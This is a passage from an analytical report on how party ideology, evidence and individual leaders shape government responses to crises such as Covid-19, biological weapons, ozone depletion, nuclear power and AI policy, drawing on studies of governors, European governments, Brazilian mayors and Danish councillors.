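In *The Pandemic Policy U-Turn*, Adolph, Amano and colleagues from the same research group then used event history analysis to study when governors began to lift the restrictions between 16 April and 6 July 2020. They counted a measure as eased when a state first allowed more activity indoors. Republican governors eased 8.9 days earlier than Democrats, other things being equal. A high Trump vote brought easing forward by another 5.2 days, and the combined effect was 14.5 days, about as large as the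 combined effect of the health indicators (14.1 days). They found no evidence that differences between the states' economies affected the timing. States with larger Black populations eased 6.7 days earlier, although Black Americans were dying at higher rates.

The gap between the parties grew from two days when governors imposed measures to nine when they eased them, mostly because events moved more slowly. In March a Democratic governor was about twice as likely as a Republican to impose a measure on a given day, and in the spring a Republican was 1.76 times as likely as a Democrat to ease one. The relative difference between the parties had not grown, but states imposed measures within a fortnight and eased them over months, so a similar relative difference produced a longer gap.

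By 6 July all fifty states had eased at least one restriction, so party again helped predict when governors would act but not whether they would. It may also have helped predict how safely they reopened, since many Republican states did so while new cases were still high.

### European governments

In *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021) found that European governments further to the right on a general left–right scale responded faster to Covid-19, as did those with more traditional, authoritarian and nationalist values. This evidence does not support a general rule that the right acts more slowly. They studied when up to 31 countries closed their schools and imposed national lockdowns, and measured speed mainly by the number of confirmed cases when a government acted, with fewer cases meaning a faster response. Economic ideology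 made no detectable difference, although they had expected parties on the economic right to delay to protect business.

More capable governments were slower to act. A country one standard deviation higher on a World Bank measure of government effectiveness had almost three times as many cases when it closed its schools. If cases were doubling every three days, that means a delay of nearly five days, more than twice the effect of party in the American states. Countries where people trust each other more were also slower. Toshkov and colleagues suggest that capable governments were too confident that they could handle an outbreak later, and that governments in high-trust societies expected people to follow advice without being forced. Countries with a separate health ministry acted faster.

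These results are weaker evidence than the American ones. Because there were so few countries, the main analysis tested each factor separately, controlling only for population. Many Eastern European countries have less effective governments, lower trust and separate health ministries, and some had nationalist governments in 2020, so it is hard to tell which of these factors led them to act quickly. The virus also reached some countries later, when the danger was clearer. The effects of government effectiveness and trust remained after controlling for the date of the first case, but the published table of checks does not include party. The finding about right-wing governments may therefore partly reflect other things Eastern European countries had in common.

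Federal and decentralised countries were slower to respond, as forecasters who rely on institutional constraints would expect. Coalitions, minority governments and second chambers made no clear difference, probably because most governments used emergency measures that concentrated power in the executive and gave veto players less chance to block a policy.

In *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, Plümper and Neumayer studied how strict restrictions were rather than how quickly governments imposed them. They used daily scores for 26 European democracies on an Oxford University index of restrictions, which runs from 0 to 100. They found no significant effect of the prime minister's party in the first wave, which they date from 25 March to 9 May 2020. From October 2020 to May 2021, countries with prime ministers from parties further to the right had stricter policies.

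In the later months, moving the prime minister's party one standard deviation to the right raised the index by 0.105 points a day, and about 96.4 per cent of each day's level carried over to the next. The effect therefore built up to 0.105 ÷ (1 − 0.964), or about 3 points. That is modest, since scores in those months typically varied by about 12 points.

The same calculation for the first wave gives about 2 points, also in the direction of stricter policies on the right, but with too much uncertainty to distinguish it from zero. Plümper and Neumayer conclude that politics did not matter at first and returned later. Their estimates for party support a more cautious conclusion, that any early effect was too small or too variable for 26 countries to reveal. (They also report the party finding of Toshkov and colleagues the wrong way round, as if left-leaning governments had closed schools sooner.)

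Different parties led the United Kingdom's four governments, with Conservatives in London, Scottish nationalists in Edinburgh, Labour in Cardiff and a power-sharing executive in Belfast. All four imposed lockdowns on 23 March, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged the response of all four "too little, too late". The inquiry also found that the other three governments relied too heavily on London, so the four decisions were not independent. Their policies later diverged. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July against advice that this was high-risk, while the others reopened more gradually. The differences in the autumn did not follow a simple left–right pattern. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly, while the Labour government in Wales was advised on 5 October that it needed more restrictions but did not impose a two-week lockdown until 23 October.

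### Why America was different

Part of the explanation is the partisan cue, a signal from party leaders to members and voters about which side to take. Trump compared the virus to flu on 4 March and still described it as under control on 15 March. That month, 33 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats called it a major threat to the population's health. A Republican governor who wanted to close businesses had to go against Trump, the party's most popular figure.

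In Europe, most opposition parties supported their governments at first. In Germany, the opposition Greens backed the government's restrictions, and in the Netherlands, a politician from an opposition party temporarily became health minister. Voters rallied behind governments whether their policies were strict or mild, so parties had little to gain by taking opposite sides. Once that support faded and people could see that countries had tried different policies, parties began to compete over restrictions as they did over other issues.

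"Right-wing" covers different beliefs in different countries. Parties that want a smaller state have a reason to resist a lockdown, but parties that value order and national authority may find one easier to accept. Plümper and Neumayer add that European conservatives tend to have older voters, who were most at risk from the virus. A forecaster who applied the American pattern to Poland or Hungary would have got the direction of the party effect wrong.

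### Populists and democracies

Populist leaders often distrust experts, so they seemed likely to respond badly. Kavakli tested this idea, along with the effect of economic ideology, across 94 countries in *Did Populist Leaders Respond to the COVID-19 Pandemic More Slowly*. Strongly populist governments introduced fewer health measures in February 2020 and fewer restrictions on movement in March, especially in rich countries. Governments on the economic right were also slower, but that effect was weaker.

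Yet according to *Pandemic Populism*, an August 2020 report from the Tony Blair Institute, 12 of the 17 populists then in power had taken the virus seriously. These findings are compatible, because a government can start late and still respond forcefully by August. As with the American governors, a label that helped predict a slow start would have been a poor guide to whether a government eventually acted.

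*Populism and COVID-19* (2021) compared populist and non-populist governments in 42 countries. Michael Bayerlein, one of the researchers, called populists "the worse crisis managers" in a press release published by idw, a German science news service, and blamed them for many avoidable deaths. But only 11 of the governments were populist, including those of Brazil, India, Hungary and the United Kingdom, so a few very bad records could strongly affect the average. Deaths also depend on factors other than policy, such as the age of the population and how early the virus arrived.

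The populist label was less informative about what governments did for people who lost work or income. *How populists governed the COVID-19 pandemic*, by Panizza, Szikra and colleagues, compared the social policies of six populist governments and concluded that populism explained their politics better than their policies.

In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) found that stronger democracies reacted more slowly but were more influenced by what other countries did. This imitation helps explain why such different governments ended up with similar policies. It also weakens the evidence from Covid-19 as a whole. If one country closes its schools because its neighbours have, their decisions are not fully independent, so thirty countries may provide much less evidence than thirty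 independent cases would.

### How a new technology would differ

Writers on catastrophic risk disagree about whether the response to Covid-19 suggests that governments will handle other dangers badly, but in some ways the pandemic was an easy case. Governments knew what a pandemic was, and many had plans for one. Experts could point to 1918, when Philadelphia held a parade during an influenza epidemic and St Louis cancelled its own. Deaths peaked at 250 per 100,000 people in Philadelphia and 50 in St Louis. In 2020 governments could also copy what Italy had just done. A new technology may have no precedent and no obvious measure to copy, so officials may rely more on their party's general views.

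The deaths were also visible. More than 30,000 Americans had died by 15 April, and governors deciding when to reopen seem to have paid most attention to deaths. Adolph and colleagues found that a low death rate brought easing forward by 10.2 days, while improving trends in cases and in positive tests, which give earlier warning, brought it forward by only about 2 days each. A laboratory's warning about an engineered virus or a dangerous AI model would be more like those early indicators. If nobody has died, governments might not converge on action as the states did, and party could then help predict whether a government acts as well as when.

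Finally, governors already had emergency powers and could close every restaurant in their state by signing an order. A forecaster in March 2020 could therefore mostly ignore the veto players who would matter for a law on AI or DNA synthesis.

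## Whether officials change course when given evidence

In the spring of 2020, governments of almost every political leaning closed schools and told people to stay at home. Perhaps officials respond to reasons, whatever their party.

Acting because a danger is already killing people is quite different from acting because an expert warns of a danger nobody can see yet. Covid-19 provides much more evidence about how officials react to deaths than about how they react to warnings.

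### Sleepwalk bias

Observers often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. The forum post *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) named this error sleepwalk bias, because the observers assume that everyone else will sleepwalk into the disaster. Its examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and fears about the Y2K computer bug.

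Part of the explanation is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also blur predictions and warnings. Somebody nearly always acts, so a warning that disaster will follow if nobody does is not very alarming. Campaigners therefore have a reason to drop the condition and predict the disaster outright.

Schubert accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster. This is more likely when the disaster arrives too fast, is hard to see coming, or worries voters less than their everyday concerns, or when preventing it requires rivals to cooperate or proves technically harder than anyone thought. Schubert suggests that advanced AI might be hard to see coming. Readers of the post replied with disasters that people had time to prevent and didn't, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. One reader pointed out that only a representative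 sample of past warnings could show whether observers are too pessimistic on average. This is a serious objection, because examples of both averted and unaverted disasters are easy to find.

Some predictions made early in the pandemic can be checked against what happened. In 2020, people who discuss catastrophic risks online began to write about a "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, the idea that governments and individuals react to imminent danger more strongly than observers expect, although they plan ahead as badly as expected. The name is a joke from a Terry Pratchett novel and means "we who are about to die don't want to". One forecast from 1 March 2020 put the eventual death toll at 190 to 760 million. Some commentators doubted that most governments could suppress the virus by copying only parts of China's policy, but within two months New Zealand and Germany had done so. British government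 advisers expected people to disobey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than they predicted.

Observers' mistakes about what governments would do and whether people would obey are better evidence that they underrated the reaction than the forecast of deaths is. Early data overstated how many infected people would need hospital treatment, which could help explain the error in the forecast but not the other mistakes.

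Even supporters of the effect think it works only while a danger is visible and near. In 2020, people could follow the number of hospital patients daily, and they relaxed when it fell. The reaction also came late, and it would probably have failed if each infected person had passed the virus to eight others instead of three or four. A forecaster who believes in the effect should therefore expect a government to do little for a long time and then suddenly do a great deal. But this prediction is nearly impossible to score unless the forecaster also names the event that will set off the reaction, because a government that has done nothing may always be about to act.

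### How far beliefs move

Experiments on officials test whether they respond to information before any disaster has happened. One way to measure the response is to ask officials what they believe, show them evidence, and ask again:

new belief = old belief + k × (evidence − old belief)

An official who ignores the evidence has a k of 0, and one who adopts it completely has a k of 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person learns, k depends on how uncertain the official and the evidence are. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve,

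k = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of evidence)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 percentage points, and a study finds an increase of 6. If the belief and the study have the same variance, k, the weight given to the study, is 0.5 and the official should now expect 4. If the study's variance is three times that of the belief, k is 0.25 and the official should expect 3.

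Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment of this kind with 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 Brazilian municipalities. The officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, and many then saw the result of a real trial. On average, they moved about a third of the way towards the evidence (k was about 0.32). They also gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result. About a quarter of them did not change their beliefs, but there was no sign that officials gave extra weight to findings that confirmed what they already thought.

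In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Respondents changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. These biases could lead them to expect almost 10 per cent more from a programme than Bayes' rule would justify. The policymakers were not significantly more biased than the researchers, but they started out more confident even though they knew less about the programmes.

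Good news in that experiment meant that a programme worked better than expected, which is very different from news about a dangerous technology. If officials have the same bias towards good news when judging technology risks, they will discount warnings of catastrophe more than they should. Hjort and colleagues found no such bias in Brazil, so it may not be universal.

### From belief to policy

Changing an official's mind matters to a forecaster only if policy changes too. In a second experiment, with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention, Hjort and colleagues invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research that had found that reminder letters to taxpayers increase payment. Of those invited, 37.9 per cent came.

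The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32 per cent of the uninvited group were using reminders, and attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, because mayors who chose to attend may have been keener on new ideas. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who never came. A 10-point effect among the 38 per cent who attended corresponds to a difference of only about 4 points between the two groups.

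A 10-point increase is impressive for a 45-minute talk, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Even if 10 points is right, hearing the evidence was only a modest predictor of adoption. A forecaster who knew that a typical mayor had attended would raise the estimated chance of adoption from 32 to 42 per cent, which would improve the expected Brier score for such mayors only from 0.25 to 0.24.

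Mayors from left-wing parties seemed somewhat more likely to adopt the letters after the session, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect of party. Hjort and colleagues had deliberately chosen a policy that was cheap, easy and not obviously politically sensitive. Mayors already wanted more tax revenue and had considerable power to act alone.

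Some evidence suggests that information also affects legislators, who have to persuade colleagues. The Niskanen Center's podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) describes a field experiment in which the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed American state legislators on pending bills. The briefings made them more likely to co-sponsor those bills, and the information spread to colleagues who shared their offices. Co-sponsoring a bill is a public act, but many co-sponsored bills never become law.

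### Evidence that officials would rather not believe

Danish politicians have argued for years about whether private firms should provide public services. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, used that argument to test whether politicians read evidence fairly. They surveyed 954 city councillors, 39 per cent of the country's total, and showed some of them made-up figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. One school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the other had 47 and 9. The first had more satisfied parents, but the second had the higher satisfaction rate, 84 per cent against 77. The other councillors saw similar figures for road maintenance.

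When the labels were neutral, such as "School A" and "School B", 73 to 77 per cent of councillors picked the better performer. Other councillors saw the same numbers labelled "public" and "private". Among those whose views fitted the right answer, 84 to 98 per cent chose it. Among those whose views were most at odds with it, only 38 to 61 per cent did, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

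Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information to support a conclusion one already favours. Councillors on both sides could do the arithmetic when the labels were neutral, so the result is hard to explain in any other way. Danish citizens showed a similar bias, so it is not limited to politicians.

Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to overcome the bias. In a third experiment, they gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures on how many patients recovered with a public or a private rehabilitation provider. Each row favoured the same provider by about the same margin. The table shows the success rates that their published estimates imply for councillors with the strongest views on each side.

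| Better provider | Councillor strongly favours | Correct with one row | Correct with five rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Private | 77% | 92% |
| Private | Public | 50% | 42% |
| Public | Public | 85% | 93% |
| Public | Private | 46% | 36% |

More evidence widened the gap between the two sides, but the increase was statistically significant only when the private provider was better. In that case, about two-thirds of the widening came from councillors who liked the correct answer and identified it more often. Among councillors who disliked it, the estimated share answering correctly fell only from 50 to 42 per cent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more data failed to persuade opponents, but much weaker evidence that it made them more stubborn.

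Dahlmann and Petersen, in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, are more optimistic about the long run. They argue that few Danish politicians can stay credible if they deny clear evidence for years, and give climate change as an example. They may be right, but a survey that takes a few minutes can't test this, and a government may not have years to change course.

### Changing together and staying apart

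American experiments suggest that officials can accept unwelcome evidence. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave local and state policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates, some of which suited Republicans better and some Democrats. Policymakers moved both their beliefs and their policy preferences towards the evidence, whichever party it suited. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reproduced the results almost perfectly.

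Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe a newer experiment in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*. They showed 232 elected local officials strong or weak evidence on policies that included rent control, cash assistance and stand-your-ground laws. Strong evidence, from several studies with large samples, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, from one small study or an anecdote, hardly changed it. Ideology affected how some officials judged the evidence. Conservatives, for instance, found strong research on cash assistance less convincing than other officials did.

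These subjects divide American parties, so officials can listen to evidence even when a subject is controversial. The format of the experiments may explain some of the difference from Denmark. Lee told officials what experts had concluded, while the Danish councillors had to work out the answer from raw figures, which left more room for wishful thinking. Officials also risk nothing by reporting a new opinion in a survey that voters and party leaders will never see.

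Officials who respond to evidence may still disagree as much as before. If evidence raises a Democrat's support for a policy from 5 to 6 and a Republican's from 3 to 4, the gap between them is still two points. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) compared American officials with the public and found that officials knew more of the facts but were just as divided by party about them.

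This helps explain how ideology and evidence can both predict a government's response. Suppose those two officials are in power in neighbouring states, and each will restrict a technology once their support for doing so reaches 6. Each new piece of evidence raises both officials' support by one point, so the Democrat acts after one piece and the Republican after three. The Republican therefore acts two days after the Democrat if evidence arrives every day, as it did in March 2020, but two years after if it arrives once a year, perhaps from a laboratory report or a near-accident. If the catastrophe happens between the first piece of evidence and the third, only the Democrat will have acted in time.

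The delay could also be much longer if officials process unwelcome evidence the way the Danish councillors did. A Republican who moves a quarter of a point with each piece of evidence would need twelve pieces to get from 3 to 6. A forecaster looking only a few years ahead might then do well by simply predicting that the Republican will not act.

### Emails about artificial intelligence

The experiment closest to technology risk measured whether politicians would pay attention to AI at all. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each email contained a story about AI, expert information about it, or, as a control, background on the think tank. Each also presented AI as a matter of either ethics or technological competition, which made six versions. The emails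 invited legislators to a webinar the researchers held in December 2021, according to an LSE blog post about the study, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, registrations and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34 per cent, but the gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices responded to the control email, 64 would respond to expert information and 67 to a story. The ethical and competitive versions attracted equal interest. Legislators in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more.

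This suggests that legislators are willing to learn about a technology before their party has taken a position on it. But legislators who click on a link or attend a webinar do not necessarily support regulation, and some may be looking for reasons to vote against it. The experiment also took place almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few companies or voters had strong views about AI laws.

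Researchers still know little about how officials form their opinions on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions of AI, a survey of 690 local officials. Such surveys record what officials think at one moment but can't show what would change their minds.

### Cheap advice and costly restrictions

The experiments suggest that officials readily adopt advice that is cheap to carry out and not associated with a party. They will also change their opinions on some divisive subjects, at least when experts tell them plainly what strong research has found. They are worst at using evidence when it counts against something they already believe and they have to interpret it themselves.

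Like the reminder letters, policies against new catastrophic risks, such as DNA screening and tests for AI models, are not yet central to either party's identity. But restricting a technology is much harder politically than sending letters. The letters cost no Brazilian company money, and a mayor who sent them could hope for extra revenue within a year. A government that restricts a technology imposes immediate losses on companies that will fight back, and it may need the agreement of several groups that can each block the policy. If the policy succeeds, the government has no visible benefit to show for it, because the disaster doesn't happen.

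The evidence is usually weaker too. Researchers can't run large trials of a catastrophe that has never occurred, so officials have to rely on expert argument, laboratory tests and accounts of near-accidents. In the American experiment, evidence from a single small study or an anecdote had little effect on local officials. Legislators' interest in stories about AI suggests that a vivid case can get a risk onto the agenda, but legislators may want stronger evidence before they vote for a costly law.

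Governments of either party therefore seem likely to begin with measures that impose a light burden, such as expert reviews, reporting requirements and voluntary tests. The White House's voluntary review of June 2026 is an example. Forecasters should be much less confident that the same evidence will produce a binding measure, and should expect ideology to matter more as proposals become more burdensome.

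Evidence may become less persuasive once the parties take sides. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) reports that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan until partisan triggers began to divide it. A party leader can cause such a split by attacking a proposal. After that, an official who accepts the evidence may have to admit that the other party was right. The next laboratory warning is then likely to change fewer minds, even if its evidence is better, and it may take visible deaths for the two parties to agree again.

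## How much depends on the individual leader

An official who accepts new evidence usually has to persuade colleagues, but a president or prime minister can sometimes decide alone. If one leader would act on a warning that another from the same party would ignore, a forecaster needs to know more than which party is in power.

Like the effect of party, a leader's effect is hard to separate from the wishes of the voters. Voters who are frightened of a technology may elect someone who promises to restrict it, but any leader of that party might have done the same. The results of policy also affect who stays in office. According to *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession, and coups are rarer when growth is strong. So if growth changes when the leader does, the change in growth may have caused the change of leader.

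### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Such deaths can come in good times or bad, so the timing of the change in leader is close to random. They left out assassinations because killers may be reacting to events in the country. Of the 1,108 national leaders in their data, who held power between 1945 and 2000, 77 died of natural causes or in accidents, and the study could use 57 of those deaths.

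For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after. The death of a good leader should lower growth and the death of a bad one should raise it, so they tested whether growth changed by more than usual in either direction. In their model,

variance of the change in growth = 2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

σ² is the ordinary variance of a country's growth from year to year, T is the number of years in each average, θ is the extra growth from a leader one standard deviation better than average, and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next leader's. If leaders make no difference, θ is 0 and only the first term remains.

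The variance was 31 per cent higher than the first term alone would produce. Growth in these countries had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the first term is 2 × 36 ÷ 5, or 14.4. If successive leaders are unrelated (ρ = 0), the extra 31 per cent is 4.5, which makes θ about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth a year. When Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

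| Leaders | Deaths | Variance compared with normal | Extra growth per year from a better leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 1.5 points |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2.1 points |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | None detected |

Among autocrats, the leader's effect on economic growth was strongest where there were no political parties, and it was much stronger where there was no legislature than where there was one. This is probably because nobody in those countries could stop a leader from carrying out policies, good or bad. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao, who forced farmers into collectives, and by 5.9 per cent a year afterwards.

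In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer found the same pattern among 339 European monarchs who ruled between about 1000 and 1800. Royal families did not know that inbreeding could harm their children's abilities, so it produced nearly random differences in ability between rulers. More able monarchs gained territory, but ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other bodies substantially limited a monarch's power.

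The result for democracies is harder to interpret. Leaders there may have had little power over growth, or they may have used their power much as their successors did. In the second case ρ is close to 1, and a death changes little even if the office is powerful. Under either explanation it makes little difference who holds the office, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which one is right. But with only 22 deaths in the sample, a modest effect could easily go undetected.

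Economists also disagree about whether autocrats matter more. Easterly and Pennings, in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth. They found that few were statistically significant, and that significant contributions were no more common in autocracies than in democracies. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, came closer to the original result using a different test. They measured how well each leader's time in office matched changes in growth, then shuffled the order of the leaders within each country a thousand times. The real order fitted better than all but three of the shuffled ones. They attributed about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries to leaders, but found little evidence of an effect in countries that had always been democracies.

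The results for American governors come closest to separating the effect of the individual leader from that of party. Individual governors had no clear effect on income or employment, but they accounted for roughly 18 per cent of the variation in property crime and in the federal aid their states received. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans left the estimates almost unchanged. Governors of the same party therefore seem to differ in ways that affect at least some outcomes that state governments influence directly.

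### A leader's past

Economic growth is only loosely related to how a government handles a dangerous technology. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in armed conflict after a leader's death and found none, but conflicts were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, used the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 to test whether a leader's past predicts decisions about force. Among leaders with regular military service, those who had never seen combat were the most likely to start a militarised dispute, which can be anything from a threat of force to a war. Allowing for a country's power, its political system and other factors, they were 55 per cent more likely to start one than leaders with no military service. Leaders who had seen combat were no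 more likely to start one, except in strongly autocratic countries and military regimes. Horowitz and Stam suggest that service makes people comfortable with force, while combat also teaches them the harm it does.

A country that expects a war may choose a soldier to lead it. Horowitz and Stam therefore controlled for whether another state had challenged the country in the previous five years, and checked leaders who had come to office in ways unlikely to reflect such a choice. The pattern remained. This makes it less likely that countries' choice of leaders explains the pattern, although people who join an army may have differed from others before they joined.

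Former rebels were also more likely to start disputes, and their background may affect how they approach catastrophic technology too. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) linked rebel experience to the pursuit of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) advised officials to worry more about proliferation when a former rebel rules a country, but stressed that this is one factor among several.

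Biography still improves a forecast only slightly. Suppose leaders with no military background have a 10 per cent chance of starting a dispute in a given year, and those who served without seeing combat therefore have a 15.5 per cent chance. A forecaster who uses 10 per cent for the second group can expect a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.131 for one who uses 15.5 per cent.

### Nixon and biological weapons

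Leaders of democracies face few checks on some decisions and many on others. An American president can close a weapons programme by order but can't enact a tax that way. Individual leaders may therefore matter more for certain responses to technology than the research on growth suggests.

When Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, the United States had been developing biological weapons for 25 years. Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist and was fighting a war in Vietnam, so his ideology suggested that he would keep the weapons. His Democratic predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, had kept them.

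Pressure to review the US biological weapons programme grew after a chemical weapons accident in March 1968, when thousands of sheep died in Utah after the army tested nerve gas nearby. Members of Congress began asking what else the army was testing, and the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review in spring 1969. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) describes them running into each other at an airport. Meselson argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons and would gain little from germ weapons, while poorer countries might copy them cheaply. Most of Nixon's advisers agreed, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability.

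Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and toxins in February 1970, but he kept America's chemical weapons. Work on defences against biological weapons continued while the government destroyed the weapons themselves, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme. The Nixon Foundation is therefore wrong that he stopped all research.

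Another Republican president would quite possibly have done the same, since Laird, a former Republican congressman, had asked for the review and the military case for the weapons was weak. The timing depended more on Nixon, because nothing forced a decision in his first year and a president more willing to defer to the Joint Chiefs could have let the programme continue.

### Reagan and the ozone layer

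In May 1985, scientists reported in *Nature* that a hole had opened in the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against regulation and, according to *Time*, had not made environmental policy a priority.

The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) reconstructs the argument inside Reagan's administration from declassified papers. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a treaty that would freeze production, cut it by 20 per cent and later by another 30. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, led the opposition, which included the budget office and several other departments. They questioned the science and fought the second cut especially hard. The attorney general, Edwin Meese, who chaired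 the council handling the question, seems to have sympathised with Hodel.

In May 1987 Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had at first been sceptical, estimated in a cost-benefit analysis that the freeze and first cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. The second cut would save another 78,700 lives. In a memo now in the National Security Archive, the council valued those lives at $106 billion, which implies about $1.3 million each.

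White House talking points from that summer, also in the National Security Archive, combined this economic case with an appeal to the country's responsibility to later generations. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, concludes that economic arguments played a significant part in the decision. DeCanio had worked for the council as an economist and so isn't a neutral source, but the timing supports this conclusion.

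On 18 June, before meeting his divided advisers, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had approved every option the State Department and the EPA supported, including the second cut.

Nobody knows exactly what persuaded Reagan. The chief American negotiator credited George Shultz, the secretary of state. The R Street Institute's *The Montreal Protocol, a little treaty that could* offers personal explanations, including Reagan's skin cancer and love of the outdoors. Conservatives in the administration were also weak that month because of the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran.

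Any Republican president would have faced much of the same pressure. Officials expected that without a treaty, the courts would force the EPA to restrict American firms alone. V&V Reader's *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* adds that companies were developing cheaper substitutes for CFCs just as the treaty came into effect. George H. W. Bush, then vice president, later supported a complete phase-out, and according to records described by History News Network, he and Reagan both wanted the United States to lead on the environment. Another Republican would therefore probably have signed some treaty. Reagan himself is most likely to have mattered in the decision on the second cut, because he had to overrule the many departments that opposed it.

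### Merkel and nuclear power

Germany's centre-right chancellor, Angela Merkel, extended the use of nuclear power, in line with her party's ideology, and then reversed the decision within months. An earlier centre-left government had agreed to phase out nuclear power by the early 2020s. In 2009 Merkel's Christian Democrats and their coalition partners, the Free Democrats, campaigned to keep the reactors open for longer. They won, and in October 2010 parliament extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. A forecaster could have predicted the extension from either the parties' ideology or their campaign promises.

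On 11 March 2011 a tsunami hit the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Three days later the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives, and she then had the oldest reactors taken off the grid. She asked Germany's reactor safety commission to inspect the plants and appointed an ethics commission to consider the future of nuclear energy. The safety commission did not find that the plants needed to close at once, but the ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the last reactor by 2022.

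Merkel, a physicist by training, said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. But she faced an election on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, a state her party had governed since 1953, and many German voters opposed nuclear power. The party lost the state to a coalition led by the Greens. The evidence from Japan and the fear of losing votes were both reasons to make the same decision, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

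Under that pressure, another Christian Democratic chancellor would probably have suspended the extension too. Conservative leaders in Bavaria also turned against nuclear power, and the Free Democrats accepted the suspension. A permanent exit so soon after the extension is more likely to have depended on Merkel, because a colleague could have waited for the inspections and then reopened the older plants. Party ideology alone would not have produced either reversal, since the conservative governments of France and Britain kept their nuclear programmes after the same disaster.

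### Trump and gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, and the most dangerous kind can make a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread. In 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for some of these experiments. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, during Trump's first term, and replaced it with case-by-case reviews.

On 5 May 2025 Trump moved in the opposite direction with an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. It also paused such funding at home until officials wrote a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research grants for up to five years. The main reason for the order was the belief, by then common among Republicans, that Covid-19 had escaped from a Chinese laboratory that had received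 American money. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, were both critics of the research and supported the order.

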